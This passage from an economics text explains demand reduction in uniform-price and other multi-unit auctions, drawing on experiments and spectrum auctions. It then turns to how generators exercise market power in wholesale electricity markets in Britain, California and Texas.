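In the double auctions above, each buyer wanted a single item. A bidder who wants several identical units has a stronger reason to bid less than they are worth to it, because any fall in the price applies to every unit it wins. Governments sell bonds, radio spectrum and emission permits to such bidders, often by uniform-price auction. Each participant bids a price for each unit it wants, and the highest bids win. In the version discussed here, winners pay the highest losing bid for each unit.

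In a uniform-price auction where every bidder wants only one unit, each bidder's best strategy is to bid its true value. List and Lucking-Reiley recount in *Demand Reduction in Multiunit Auctions* (2000) that the economist William Vickrey recommended the format for such bidders in 1961. He warned that the argument fails once bidders want more than one unit, but many economists who later recommended uniform pricing for government debt overlooked the warning.

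Suppose two units are for sale. Bidder A values each at 10 euros, and bidder B wants only one, which it values at 6.

| | A bids 10 for each unit | A bids 10 for one unit only |
|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | €6 | €0 |
| Units to A / B | 2 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| A's surplus | €8 | €10 |
| B's surplus | €0 | €6 |
| Seller's revenue | €12 | €0 |
| Total value | €20 | €16 |

By bidding for only one unit, A gives up a profit of 4 euros on the second unit but saves 6 euros on the first. Economists use the term demand reduction for bidding for fewer units than one wants at the going price to pay less for the rest. The seller loses 12 euros, of which 8 go to the two bidders and 4 are wasted because B gets a unit that A values more.

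A has no reason to bid below its value for the first unit. That bid sets the price only if it is the highest losing bid, and then A wins nothing and pays nothing. But its bid for the second unit can set the price A pays for the first.

A can gain from demand reduction without knowing B's value. Suppose A values each unit at 90 euros and knows only that B's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 euros. If A raises its second bid from 40 to 41 euros, it has a 1% chance of overtaking B and gaining about 50 euros, for an average gain of 50 cents. But it has a 59% chance of still being outbid by B and paying a euro more for its first unit, for an average cost of 59 cents. The cost exceeds the gain at every starting bid, so A does best to bid nothing for the second unit.

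*Behavior in Multi-Unit Demand Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1999) shows that when values are evenly spread, this holds no matter how many rivals want one unit each. The second bid matters only when all rivals but one have bid less, so A in effect always faces one rival. But that situation becomes rarer as rivals are added, and the losses shrink. In the paper's calculations with three rivals, demand reduction by one bidder who wants both units wastes 3.1% of the attainable value and lowers revenue by 20% compared with honest bidding. With five rivals, the figures are 1.4% and 8%.

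### Why larger bidders hold back more

In *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions*, Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014) prove that uniform-price auctions are inefficient in nearly all cases where bidders want several units. In their first model, each bidder has a constant value per unit up to a limit on how much it can use. With independent private values, an efficient equilibrium exists only if all bidders have the same limit and the supply is a whole multiple of that limit.

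Suppose 100 units are for sale. If each bidder can use 50, the two with the highest values win everything. The third-highest sets the price but wins nothing, so honest bidding is an equilibrium. If each can use only 40, the top two win 80 units and the third wins the remaining 20. The third bidder's losing bids for the other 20 units it wants then set the price it pays. It therefore gains by lowering its bids for later units, and some of those units may go to a fourth bidder who values them less.

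In the second model, each further unit is worth less to a bidder than the one before. Bidders submit whole demand schedules, as in the thin markets described earlier. They bid less for the last unit they win than it is worth to them, and the difference equals their price impact times the number of units they win.

In an example with three bidders and 12 units, the first unit is worth about 16 euros to the large bidder and about 10 euros to each of the two small ones, and each further unit is worth 1 euro less. With this many bidders, each extra unit a bidder buys raises the price by 1 euro.

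| | Honest bids | Equilibrium bids |
|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | €8 | €4 |
| Units to the large bidder | 8 | 6 |
| Units to each small bidder | 2 | 3 |
| Value of the large bidder's last unit | €8 | €10 |
| Value of each small bidder's last unit | €8 | €7 |
| Seller's revenue | €96 | €48 |
| Total value | €132 | €129 |

The large bidder stops at 6 units although another is worth 10 euros to it and the price is only 4, because one more unit would raise the cost of the 6 it already has. A small bidder has only 3 units on which to pay more, so it holds back half as much. The large bidder ends up with too little and the small ones with too much. (The same logic in reverse gives a large electricity generator a reason to hold back supply.)

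Revenue halves in this example, but only 2.3% of the total value is lost. Value is lost only when bidders hold back by different amounts. If the three bidders were identical, with a first unit worth 12 euros to each, the price would again fall from 8 to 4 euros, but no value would be lost, as with identical users of the Kelly mechanism.

### Uniform-price and pay-as-bid auctions

The main alternative is the pay-as-bid auction, in which winners pay what they bid, so bidders offer less than each unit is worth to them. But bidding less for a second unit doesn't lower the price paid for the first, so the incentive for demand reduction described above disappears.

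Ausubel and colleagues compare the formats for two bidders and two units, where each bidder values both units equally. In the first case below, each bidder's value per unit is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100 euros. In the second, one bidder's value ranges from 0 to 67 euros and the other's from 0 to 133.

| Auction and equilibrium | Equal bidders: total value / revenue | Unequal bidders: total value / revenue |
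|---|---|---|
| Pay-as-bid | €133 / €67 | €142 / €61 |
| Uniform-price, honest bids | €133 / €67 | €144 / €56 |
| Uniform-price, no bids for a second unit | €100 / €0 | €100 / €0 |

A pay-as-bid auction is efficient when the two bidders' values come from the same distribution, because both bid half their value for each unit and the one with the higher value wins both. If one bidder's values tend to be lower, that bidder faces tougher competition and bids closer to its value, so it sometimes wins units that the stronger bidder values more.

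Whether the two bidders are equal or unequal, the uniform-price auction has an efficient equilibrium in which they bid their true values, and another in which they split the units and pay nothing. Splitting leaves equal bidders both better off. It also raises the combined profit of unequal bidders, but the stronger one earns less on average than when both bid their true values. If the second unit is worth even slightly less to each bidder than the first, bidding true values is no longer an equilibrium. The zero-price split is then the only equilibrium in which both bidders follow the same rule and bid more when their values are higher. When a second unit is worth little to anybody, though, giving each bidder one is usually efficient, and the uniform-price auction is then more efficient than pay-as-bid.

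Which auction raises more revenue also depends on the setting. For identical bidders with steadily falling values, Ausubel and colleagues prove that pay-as-bid brings the seller more on average than the uniform-price auction. But the uniform-price auction leaves bidders more profit, so it may attract more of them, and one or two extra bidders can reverse the ranking. The uniform-price auction's revenue is also less risky when there are many bidders. Ausubel and colleagues conclude that which rule is better is an empirical question.

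In the 1990s, the five largest bidders in US Treasury auctions typically bought nearly half of an issue. Their share fell by 10 percentage points when the Treasury tried uniform pricing, and in 1998 the Treasury adopted uniform pricing for all its marketable securities. Ausubel and colleagues see the wider participation as support for this format, which reduces the disadvantage of small bidders who cannot guess the clearing price well. Evidence on revenue from the trial was inconclusive. Using data from Turkish debt auctions, Ali Hortaçsu and David McAdams estimated that pay-as-bid had raised more than uniform pricing would have, but they could not reject equal expected revenue.

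A third format, the multi-unit Vickrey auction, removes the incentive to hold back. Each winner pays the amount of the losing bids that its own bids displaced. In the first example, A would win both units and pay 6 euros in total, because it displaced only B's bid. Its surplus would be 14 euros, more than it gets from demand reduction, and the total value would be the full 20 euros. Experimenters often use this format as a benchmark for truthful bidding.

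### Sports cards in Orlando

List and Lucking-Reiley compared uniform pricing with the Vickrey rule at a sports card show in Orlando in June 1998. They ran 164 auctions, half under each rule, and offered two copies of the same card to two bidders in each. The 328 cards sold had a total book value of nearly 10,000 dollars. Each person first checked their understanding of the rules on a practice sheet, then bid in only one auction without knowing who the other bidder was.

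For the cards with a book value of about 70 dollars, bidders held back on the second unit as the theory predicts:

| | Dealers: Vickrey | Dealers: uniform-price | Collectors: Vickrey | Collectors: uniform-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average first bid | $49.60 | $62.67 | $51.82 | $62.35 |
| Average second bid | $41.77 | $30.60 | $28.82 | $16.62 |
| Auctions in which the bidders got one card each | 23% | 87% | 56% | 85% |
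| Average revenue for two cards | $72.87 | $76.13 | $51.06 | $48.71 |

For cards worth 3 dollars, the differences in bids were small and not statistically significant. List and Lucking-Reiley suggest that people make the effort to bid strategically only when enough money is at stake.

Across all the cards, the two bidders got one card each in 65% of the uniform-price auctions and 42% of the Vickrey auctions. This suggests that demand reduction changed who got the cards, but it doesn't measure how much value was lost. The researchers could not observe what the cards were worth to the bidders, and a collector may value a second copy much less than the first, which would make a split efficient. The dealers' results are better evidence of inefficiency, since a dealer can often resell the second copy as easily as the first.

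The higher first bids in the uniform-price auctions are a puzzle, because bidding one's true value for the first unit is the best strategy under both the uniform-price and Vickrey rules. These higher bids roughly offset the lower second bids, and revenue did not differ significantly for any card. The experiment therefore gives some evidence of inefficiency but none of lost revenue. It also relies on bidders bidding their true values under the Vickrey rule. David Porter and Roumen Vragov repeated the experiment in a laboratory, where they knew each bidder's values. They found substantial departures from true-value bidding under both rules, but more demand reduction under uniform pricing.

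### Laboratory auctions with known values

Kagel and Levin told their subjects, students in Pittsburgh, what each unit was worth to them, which let the researchers measure efficiency directly. Each student could buy up to two units, both worth the same amount to that student, drawn from between 0 and 7.50 dollars. Two units were for sale, and the students bid against three or five computers that each wanted one unit and bid its true value. In the uniform-price auction, the students' best strategy was to bid their true value for the first unit and zero for the second.

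In sealed-bid auctions, 61% of second bids were more than 5 cents below the unit's value, compared with 12% of first bids. But only about a fifth of second bids were close to zero. A third of the students consistently bid more than the first unit was worth to them. Because students bid too much on both units, revenue was 14% above the theoretical prediction. Efficiency was 97.3% of the maximum, almost exactly as predicted, but only because two errors offset each other. Overbidding on first units took some units from rivals who valued them more. Students also held back less than predicted on second units, which gave some units to the bidders who valued them most. Without the persistent overbidders, the auctions lost only half as much value as the theory predicts.

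Students came much closer to the theory when the price rose gradually on a screen and they could see rivals drop out. They won both units in 1.7% of these auctions, compared with 15.3% of the sealed-bid ones. Suppose a student values each unit at 6 dollars, and all rivals but one have dropped out by the time the price reaches 4 dollars. If she drops her second bid now, the auction ends and she makes 2 dollars on one unit. If she keeps it, the last rival may drop out before the price reaches 6 dollars, at 5 on average, and she then makes an average of 1 dollar on each of two units, the same total. If the rival stays in beyond 6 dollars, she makes nothing. Dropping the second bid is therefore better, but this is hard to work out in advance when submitting a sealed bid.

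Kagel and Levin tested this explanation by hiding the dropouts while the price rose. Students then bid much as they did in the sealed-bid auctions, so the rising price alone did not help them.

They also tested an ascending version of the Vickrey auction designed by Lawrence Ausubel. A bidder wins a unit as soon as rivals no longer want enough units to take it, and pays the price at that moment. In the first example, A would get one unit for free, because B wants only one of the two, and the other for 6 euros when B drops out. In this format, only 21% of second bids were more than 5 cents below value. In theory it should bring in more revenue than the sealed-bid uniform-price auction, but it brought in less, largely because bidders in the uniform-price auction overbid.

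The computer rivals made the experiment easy to interpret, but they could not respond to demand reduction by holding back as well. Engelmann and Grimm (2006), in *Bidding Behavior in Multi-Unit Auctions*, put two people against each other for two units. Each bidder's value was the same for both units and equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100. Each pair played ten rounds together. Nine or ten pairs played each of five formats, with these results:

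| Format | Units that went to the bidder who valued them more | Share of attainable value | Revenue as a share of revenue at the honest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-price, ascending | 74% | 87.6% | 69% |
| Uniform-price, sealed-bid | 81% | 92.9% | 107% |
| Vickrey, sealed-bid | 82.5% | 93.3% | 96% |
| Vickrey, ascending | 84% | 95.6% | 85% |
| Pay-as-bid | 83% | 96.5% | 111% |

If all pairs had split the units at a price of zero, half of the units would have gone to the bidder who valued them more, and the expected value would in theory have been 75% of the maximum. The ascending uniform-price auction came about halfway between that outcome and full efficiency. Three of its ten pairs almost always dropped their second bids at zero. In the sealed-bid version, only one person ever bid zero for a second unit, and efficiency was about the same as in the sealed-bid Vickrey auction.

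An ascending auction makes it easier to coordinate, since one bidder can immediately stop bidding on one unit and wait for the other to do the same. Engelmann and Grimm found that pairs who played the ascending version first kept some of this coordination when they switched to sealed bids. In those sealed-bid auctions, only 67.5% of units went to the bidder who valued them most, and revenue was 71% of what truthful bidding would have raised.

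Playing with the same partner for ten rounds may also have encouraged cooperation for its own sake. Some bidders also tried to cooperate in the ascending Vickrey auction, where cooperation is not an equilibrium. It broke down after a few rounds, and the auction delivered 99.6% of the attainable value in the last five rounds. Efficiency did not improve in the ascending uniform-price auction, where splitting the units is an equilibrium. In questionnaires afterwards, several participants said they had tried to cooperate, but none described the outcome as an equilibrium.

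These experiments involve very few people, and demand reduction weakens as more take part. Reiley, List and Engelbrecht-Wiggans (2004), in *Demand reduction in a multi-unit auctions with varying numbers of bidders*, sold dozens of baseball cards and found that demand reduction became much smaller and harder to detect as the number of bidders rose. *Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying number of bidders and units* (2014) reports that adding bidders, units or both significantly reduces the effect.

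### The German spectrum auction of 1999

In October 1999, the German government auctioned ten blocks of radio spectrum for GSM, the second generation of mobile phone networks, selling them all at once in an ascending auction. The auction ended after two rounds, with the two main bidders winning five blocks each. Ausubel and colleagues describe the first round as a proposal to split the blocks and the second as its acceptance.

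Bidders in this kind of auction can switch between identical blocks, so prices tend to equalise even though it is not formally a uniform-price auction. A firm that bids for a sixth block therefore pushes up the price it pays for the other five. Firms can also use early bids to suggest to each other how to divide the blocks, which is why Ausubel and colleagues expect more demand reduction in such auctions than in sealed-bid ones.

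In *Low Price Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions*, Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter (2001) call Germany's 1999 GSM spectrum auction probably the clearest example of a low price in a simultaneous ascending auction. They prove that their model has only one perfect equilibrium, meaning one in which each bidder's plan remains its best choice at every stage of the bidding. In that equilibrium, prices are low and the blocks go to the firms that value them most.

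A low price can leave the allocation efficient. Suppose two firms are bidding for ten blocks, and each values its first five at 100 million euros apiece and any further blocks at 40 million. The efficient division is five each. If both firms kept bidding for a sixth block until the price reached 40 million, they would still get five each and would pay 400 million euros in total. By stopping early, they keep most of that money. This is a transfer from taxpayers and wastes nothing within the auction. If one firm valued a sixth block at 120 million instead, the equal split would waste 20 million.

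Whether the actual division was efficient therefore depends on what the blocks were worth to the firms, and the winning bids in a two-round auction are weak evidence of that. Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter had also advised one of the bidders, which gave them inside knowledge of the auction and a stake in how it looked. Even a pure transfer from the government to the bidders may reduce efficiency outside the auction, because a government that earns less from sales may raise more through taxes, which distort other decisions.

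Other spectrum auctions show how much money is at stake in the decision to hold back. In a US auction of narrowband licences in 1994, the paging company PageNet cut its bidding from three large licences to two, although the price was still below what a third was worth to it. In Germany's auction of third-generation licences in August 2000, Deutsche Telekom could probably have ended the auction quickly after round 127 by bidding for two blocks instead of three. It kept bidding for three for about 40 more rounds, ended up with two anyway and paid about 2 billion dollars more for them.

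Three months later, Austria held an auction with essentially the same rules and bidders. Adjusted for population, starting prices were a seventh of the final German level. All but one of the bidders held back at the first opportunity, and the auction ended after 14 rounds with prices only 15% above their starting level.

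## Market power in wholesale electricity markets

Large participants in wholesale electricity markets are usually sellers, who gain by holding back supply, whereas the large buyers in bond and spectrum auctions gained by holding back demand. Generating companies offer power at a range of prices, and the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers until they cover demand. In most of the markets below, every seller then receives the price of the last offer needed. A company with many plants therefore earns more on all the power it sells if it can raise that price.

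Electricity markets provide unusually direct evidence of this behaviour. Grid operators record each plant's bids and hourly output, and economists can estimate its generating costs from its fuel efficiency and the price of fuel. Storage is expensive, so stocks do little to smooth prices. Most customers pay a retail price that doesn't change from hour to hour, so demand barely responds to the wholesale price. An analyst who knows demand and the plants' costs can therefore calculate what price-taking sellers would have charged.

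### A pivotal supplier

Suppose customers use 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) in one hour at any price up to a legal cap of 250 euros per MWh. One firm can produce 60 MWh and two others 30 MWh each, all at a cost of 40 euros per MWh. Capacity exceeds demand by 20 MWh, so price-taking firms would sell at 40 euros. But the two small firms can produce only 60 MWh together, so the large firm is a pivotal supplier and can still sell 40 MWh if it asks for 250 euros.

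| | All firms take the price as given | Large firm asks for €250 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per MWh | €40 | €250 |
| Customers' payments | €4,000 | €25,000 |
| Production cost | €4,000 | €4,000 |
| Large firm's profit | €0 | €8,400 |
| Small firms' combined profit | €0 | €12,600 |

The extra 21,000 euros are a pure transfer from customers to the firms, since customers use the same amount of power and it costs the same to produce. The small firms gain more than the firm that raised the price, because they sell everything they can produce. Each small firm is also pivotal, because 10 MWh of demand can't be met without it, so it could push the price to the cap by itself. But every firm would rather have another firm withhold power.

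Waste arises when costlier plants replace cheaper ones. Suppose the small firms' power costs 70 euros per MWh instead of 40. Price-taking firms would use all 60 MWh of the large firm's capacity and 40 MWh from the small firms, at a price of 70 euros. If the large firm sells only 40 MWh at the price cap, the small firms must produce 20 MWh more, at an extra cost of 30 euros per MWh. This wastes 600 euros, while customers pay 18,000 euros more.

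Measures of concentration are a poor guide to this kind of power. The Herfindahl index of the three firms' capacities is 3,750 whether demand is 100 MWh or 50 MWh, although no firm is pivotal at 50 MWh. Ten firms with 12 MWh each have an index of only 1,000, but each is pivotal if demand is 110 MWh. The formula that links a firm's markup to its share and the responsiveness of demand can also give impossible results. If a 1% price rise cut demand by 0.05%, a firm with a 10% share would have a Lerner index of 200%, but a markup cannot exceed 100% of the price.

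*Predicting market power in wholesale electricity markets* (Newbery, 2008) calls such results implausible and examines an alternative, the residual supply index. A firm's index is the total capacity of all the other firms divided by demand, and the firm is pivotal if its index is below one. In the example, the index is 0.6 for the large firm and 0.9 for each small one.

### England and Wales

Economists test for market power by comparing the actual price with a calculated price for a market of price-taking firms. England and Wales was an early test case because two companies dominated generation there after privatisation. In *Competition in the British Electricity Spot Market*, Green and Newbery (1992) modelled two companies that submit whole supply schedules and found a Nash equilibrium with prices far above marginal cost and substantial waste.

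*Measuring Duopoly Power in the British Electricity Spot Market* (Wolfram, 1999) estimated actual markups, both from direct measures of marginal cost and by several methods that need no cost data. All the estimates put prices above marginal cost, but well below what most models of two dominant sellers predict. Wolfram names regulation, the threat of new competitors and financial contracts among the likely reasons prices were lower than predicted.

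Fixed-price contracts can reverse a seller's incentive to raise the market price. Suppose the pivotal firm with 60 MWh had already sold 50 MWh at a fixed price. If it pushed the market price to the cap of 250 euros, it would generate 40 MWh and have to buy the other 10 at that price, leaving it 2,100 euros worse off than at a market price of 40 euros. If it had sold only 30 MWh in advance, it would still gain by raising the price, but by 2,100 euros instead of the 8,400 it would gain without contracts.

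Firms sell in advance partly because each gains if it alone does so, but when they all do, they produce more and earn less. *On the Inefficiency of Forward Markets in Leader-Follower Competition* (Cai, Agarwal and Wierman, 2016) shows that advance sales can instead increase market power when some firms have to fix their output early and their more flexible rivals have limited capacity. Advance sales may push the flexible firms up to their capacity limits, and the other firms can then profit by producing less.

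The companies in England and Wales did bid strategically. *Strategic Bidding in a Multi-Unit Auction*, a study of the daily auction, reports evidence that companies raised their bids on later units, the supply-side counterpart of demand reduction. Crawford et al. (2007) use a model in which the firm that sets the price behaves differently from the others. The model predicts markups of 22–23% in hours of peak demand, very close to Wolfram's estimates.

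More recent evidence for Great Britain points to stronger competition. Guo and Castagneto Gissey (2019) could not reject the hypothesis that generators passed on changes in gas and carbon permit costs in full to the wholesale price between 2015 and 2018, which they take as a sign of a competitive market in most hours. The test is indirect, though, because a firm that adds a constant amount to its costs would also pass on every increase in full.

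### California, 1998 to 2000

California opened its wholesale market in 1998, and prices rose sharply in the summer of 2000. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, examined how much of the increase came from market power. By the usual measures, the sellers were not large. In July 1999 the biggest independent generating company owned about 9% of capacity. Pacific Gas & Electric owned more and Southern California Edison less, but these two big utilities bought more power than they sold, so they had no incentive to raise prices.

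For each hour from June 1998 to October 2000, the researchers calculated a price-taking benchmark as follows.

1. They took total demand and subtracted the output of nuclear, wind and solar plants, which run whenever they can. They also subtracted the observed output of hydroelectric and geothermal plants.
2. They ranked the remaining plants, nearly all gas-fired, by the cost of producing one more MWh. This included fuel, maintenance and, for plants around Los Angeles, pollution permits.
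3. They removed plants at random, according to each one's probability of breaking down, and repeated this 100 times.
4. Less power flows in from other states when the price is lower. They estimated how much less from importers' bids and added the shortfall to what California's own plants had to produce.
5. They took the cost of the last plant needed in each of the 100 trials and averaged the results.

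Over the 29 months, buyers paid $5.55 billion more than they would have at the benchmark prices. This excess was 33% of their total bill. The following table covers June to October of each year.

| Million dollars | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual payments | 1,672 | 2,041 | 8,977 |
| Payments at benchmark prices | 1,247 | 1,659 | 4,529 |
| Excess payments | 425 | 382 | 4,448 |
| Part of the excess that went on costlier production | 44 | 55 | 347 |
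| This waste as a share of the lowest possible production cost | 6% | 6% | 14% |

As in the example with three firms, most of the excess was a transfer to sellers, who kept more than nine tenths of the 4.4 billion dollars in 2000. The waste may be less than the estimated 347 million dollars, because 221 million of that is the extra cost of imports, and importers' bids may have included a profit margin. But these figures leave out slower effects of high prices, which can encourage companies to build unneeded plants or drive away industries that use a lot of power.

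The excess varied with the season, as theory predicts. From December to April, when demand is low and rivers are full, it was less than 2% of payments in both years, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In June 2000 the average price was $120 per MWh and the benchmark was $54.

Borenstein and colleagues found little sign that sellers behaved differently in 2000 than before. Markups had always risen with the demand that California's own gas plants had to cover, and in late summer 2000 imports were only about half as large as a year earlier. The gas plants' average output rose from 5,690 to 10,007 megawatts, so at least one seller was pivotal in far more hours. Marginal costs had also nearly tripled, which made the same percentage markup much larger in dollars.

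Waste within California was greatest at intermediate levels of demand and fell as the system approached its limits, although markups kept rising. When nearly every plant has to run, a firm can raise the price by withholding very little output, so only a little production shifts from cheaper plants to costlier ones.

### Disputes over the benchmark

Joskow and Kahn (2002) also found evidence that large firms in California withheld output. Southern California Edison, one of the utilities that had to buy at the high prices, commissioned their research. Hogan and Harvey (2001) disputed such findings in *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power in California*. Their opponents described them as arguing that flaws in the market's design, and the resulting uncertainty for generators, could explain everything that looked like market power. They replied that Hogan and Harvey offered no competitive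 benchmark of their own.

Borenstein and colleagues concede that their figures include the effects of confusion and poor market design. But they argue that most of the design flaws would have been harmless if firms had acted as price-takers, and that a persistent flaw would have raised prices in winter too.

Another objection, made in a critique published by the Cato Institute, is that nobody would build a power plant if prices covered only fuel and other running costs, so some margin over these costs is normal even in a competitive market. The California benchmark allows for much of this, because every plant receives the running cost of the most expensive one needed. Under this benchmark, price-taking sellers would have earned $2.1 billion above their running costs in summer 2000. When a trial left too few working plants to meet demand, the researchers set the benchmark at the price cap.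 Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak also argue in an earlier paper, *Diagnosing Market Power in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (2000), that competitive pricing at times of peak demand cannot explain the prices they observed.

Other disputes were about whether the benchmark left out real costs:

- **Sales to other states:** some observers argued that California sellers asked for high prices because they could get as much elsewhere. The state exported more power than it imported in only 17 of 22,681 hours.
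- **Water:** a dam's owner may save water for hours when the price is higher. By using the dams' actual output, the researchers could only overstate the lowest possible production cost, and their tests suggest that the effect on prices goes the same way.
- **Breakdowns:** the researchers used typical breakdown rates and not actual outages, because a firm may choose when to close a plant in order to raise the price. If plants really did fail more often than usual in 2000, the benchmark is too low.
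- **Starting up:** a plant uses fuel before it delivers any power. Borenstein and colleagues put these costs at 39 million dollars for the whole period, less than 1% of the excess payments.

Start-up costs and similar constraints matter more for estimates of waste. Mansur's *Measuring Welfare in Restructured Electricity Markets* studied a market covering Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland. The usual method put production costs there 13–21% above the competitive level. Mansur's method, which accounts for the constraints, lowers the figure to 3–8%, as Hortaçsu and Puller report in the Texas study below. An estimate of waste is a small difference between two large costs, so a modest error in either changes it a great deal. Such constraints are much less likely to explain the gap of 66 dollars per MWh between the price and the benchmark in June 2000.

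### Small firms in Texas

The California benchmark covers the market as a whole, so it does not show whether individual firms bid in their own best interest. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, tested this in Texas, where generators sell most of their power under contracts and schedule their output a day ahead. The grid operator then runs an auction for the difference between scheduled output and actual demand, which is 2–5% of all power. Firms bid by stating how much they would raise or lower their output at each price.

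Hortaçsu and Puller estimated each firm's costs from the plants it had running and inferred from its bids how much power it had already sold under contract. A firm that still has power to sell wants a high price and bids above its cost, while one that has sold more than it plans to produce wants a low price and bids below its cost. The quantity at which a firm's bid equals its cost is therefore the quantity under contract. They then worked out each firm's most profitable bids against its rivals' actual ones for 6:00 to 6:15 on weekday evenings between September 2001 and January 2003.

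Reliant, one of the two largest firms, earned 79% of the extra profit it could have made by bidding optimally instead of staying out of the auction. TXU, the largest, earned 39%, and most small firms earned less than 20%. The small firms priced themselves out of the auction, rather than selling too cheaply as a price-taker with market power would. Guadalupe Power Partners, for example, had a plant that could raise or lower its output at a marginal cost of 28 dollars per MWh, but in one auction it offered no increase below 33 dollars and no reduction above 11 dollars.

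Firms could have done better without secret information. Each would have earned about 99% of the maximum on average by bidding its best reply to its rivals' bids from three days earlier. Hortaçsu and Puller think that small firms found it too expensive to set up a capable trading desk. One market participant estimated that even a simple one would cost $3 million to start and $1 million a year to run.

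Because of the steep bids, meeting the difference between schedules and demand cost 27% more than it would have if every firm had bid its marginal cost. The six firms that bid most profitably caused only 19% of this extra cost, and the others caused 81%. The estimate uses only 62 of 220 periods, mostly from the market's first six months, because data for some small firms were missing. It also covers only the small share of power that went through the auction.

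In a follow-up, *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) model how far ahead each firm thinks. They assume that a firm at level 0 offers nothing beyond what it has already sold. A firm at level 1 chooses its best response to rivals it believes are at level 0, and a firm at each higher level responds to a mixture of the levels below. They estimate that larger firms think further ahead, and that the smallest had about a 50% chance of being at level 0.

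In autumn 2002, a breakdown at a nuclear plant took 2,300 megawatts out of the market for two months, which allowed a separate test of strategic bidding. With less competing capacity, every firm had more influence on the price, so a strategic firm should have made its bids steeper. The three largest firms did, but the three smallest did not, although they responded to changes in their own costs.

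Hortaçsu and colleagues then simulated what would happen to production costs in the auction if some firms improved their bidding or merged their trading desks:

| Change | Production cost when the grid needs more power | Production cost when it needs less |
|---|---|---|
| Six smallest firms bid as well as the median firm | −7.0% | −18.4% |
| Smallest firm merges with the largest | −2.6% | −6.5% |
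| Median firm merges with the largest | +10.3% | +10.4% |
| Two largest firms merge | +18.4% | +48.7% |

In the simulated mergers, the larger firm's traders take over the bidding for both firms. The smallest firm's plants run more often because these traders offer their power at a reasonable price, and this outweighs the extra market power. Mergers between bigger firms have the opposite effect. The simulations keep contracts and day-ahead schedules fixed, although a real merger might change them. Pakes (2017), commenting on a draft of the study, noted that it had to make detailed assumptions that nobody had tested, but considered this a reasonable place to start.

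### When spare capacity runs out

Theory also predicts that trouble grows quickly as spare capacity shrinks. Ndrio, Alshehri and Bose (2020), in *A Scalar-Parameterized Mechanism For Two-Sided Markets*, study a selling counterpart of the Kelly mechanism. Each supplier has the same capacity, κ, and submits a single number θ. At a price of p it then supplies

κ − θ/p

so its output approaches its capacity as the price rises. Customers need a fixed amount of power and may buy more if the price is low enough.

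Ndrio and colleagues prove that the market has no Nash equilibrium if a supplier is pivotal, because customers will pay any price for the power they must have, so the pivotal supplier can always gain by asking for more. If no supplier is pivotal, there is exactly one equilibrium. In it, a supplier that sells s units acts like a price-taker whose marginal cost is higher by a factor of 1 + s/a, where a is the capacity the other suppliers would have left after covering the fixed demand without it.

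Take five suppliers with 30 MWh each and a cost of 20 euros per MWh, and customers who want only their fixed amount:

| Fixed demand (MWh) | Capacity the other four would have left (MWh) | Price per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | €24 |
| 100 | 20 | €40 |
| 115 | 5 | €112 |
| 119 | 1 | €496 |

The market has 150 MWh of capacity, so a fifth of it is idle even in the last row. Once demand exceeds 120 MWh, every supplier is pivotal. In practice a price cap would stop the price from rising further.

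Their guarantee for total value weakens in the same way. The equilibrium achieves at least three quarters of what customers' power is worth in the efficient allocation, minus the efficient production cost multiplied by 1 + κ/a. The multiplier is 1.5 in the first row and 31 in the last, so the guarantee becomes uninformative as spare capacity runs out. The actual loss can be smaller than the bound allows, and Ndrio and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight. In the table no value is lost, because all five suppliers have the same costs and customers buy the same amount at any price. But they point out that in the Cournot model, where firms choose quantities, the loss can be arbitrarily large when demand barely responds to price.

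### Flexible demand

Customers who respond to the price would weaken pivotal suppliers. If the customers in the first example cut their use by 40 MWh whenever the price went above 100 euros, the small firms could meet all the remaining demand, and the large firm would sell nothing at a higher price. Poletti and Wright (2017), in *Real-Time Pricing and Imperfect Competition in Electricity Markets*, find that if generators have market power, peak prices fall and off-peak prices rise when more consumers pay prices that follow the wholesale market. Consumers gain, including those who keep their old contracts, while generators' profits fall.

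However, flexible customers can also create peaks. *Efficiency-Risk Tradeoffs in Dynamic Oligopoly Markets* (Huang, 2013) models users who have to finish a job by a deadline, such as charging a car, and can choose when to draw power. Users who cooperate to minimise their joint cost do better on average than users who each minimise their own, but cause more extreme spikes in demand.

Huang's reasoning also applies to price-takers who forecast prices correctly, though Huang does not model them separately. These users shift demand between periods until they expect the same price in both, which also minimises total cost when the price equals marginal cost. A large user that anticipates its effect on the price shifts less demand, to avoid raising the price in the cheaper period.

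Suppose the price is proportional to total demand, and other customers need 130 MWh today and are expected to need 100 MWh tomorrow. A flexible user needs 50 MWh by the end of tomorrow.

| | User takes prices as given | User anticipates its effect on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible use today / tomorrow | 10 / 40 MWh | 17.5 / 32.5 MWh |
| Total demand today | 140 MWh | 147.5 MWh |
| Total demand tomorrow, as expected | 140 MWh | 132.5 MWh |
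| Total demand tomorrow if others need 130 MWh again | 170 MWh | 162.5 MWh |

The price-taking user spreads demand perfectly if the forecast is right. If tomorrow turns out as bad as today, it has more postponed demand, which it cannot postpone again. Demand spikes in Huang's simulations likewise come mostly when many jobs have piled up and there are no new flexible users to absorb the shock. Suppliers in that model always charge marginal cost. With strategic suppliers, a spike would do further damage by bringing demand closer to the level at which one of them becomes pivotal.

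## Laboratory markets with few traders

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what each unit is worth to a buyer and what it costs a seller, so economists don't have to estimate the competitive price as they did for California's electricity market. These experiments provide the strongest evidence that markets with few traders can work almost as well as large ones.

The economist Vernon Smith began publishing laboratory market experiments in 1962. Most such experiments use the continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers call out bids and asks whenever they like, everyone sees the offers, and a trade happens as soon as someone accepts one. Traders know only their own values or costs. Martinelli, Wang and Zheng (2022), in *Competition with indivisibilities and few traders*, write that with as few as eight people, prices in these markets converge to the competitive level and traders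 capture all the possible gains.

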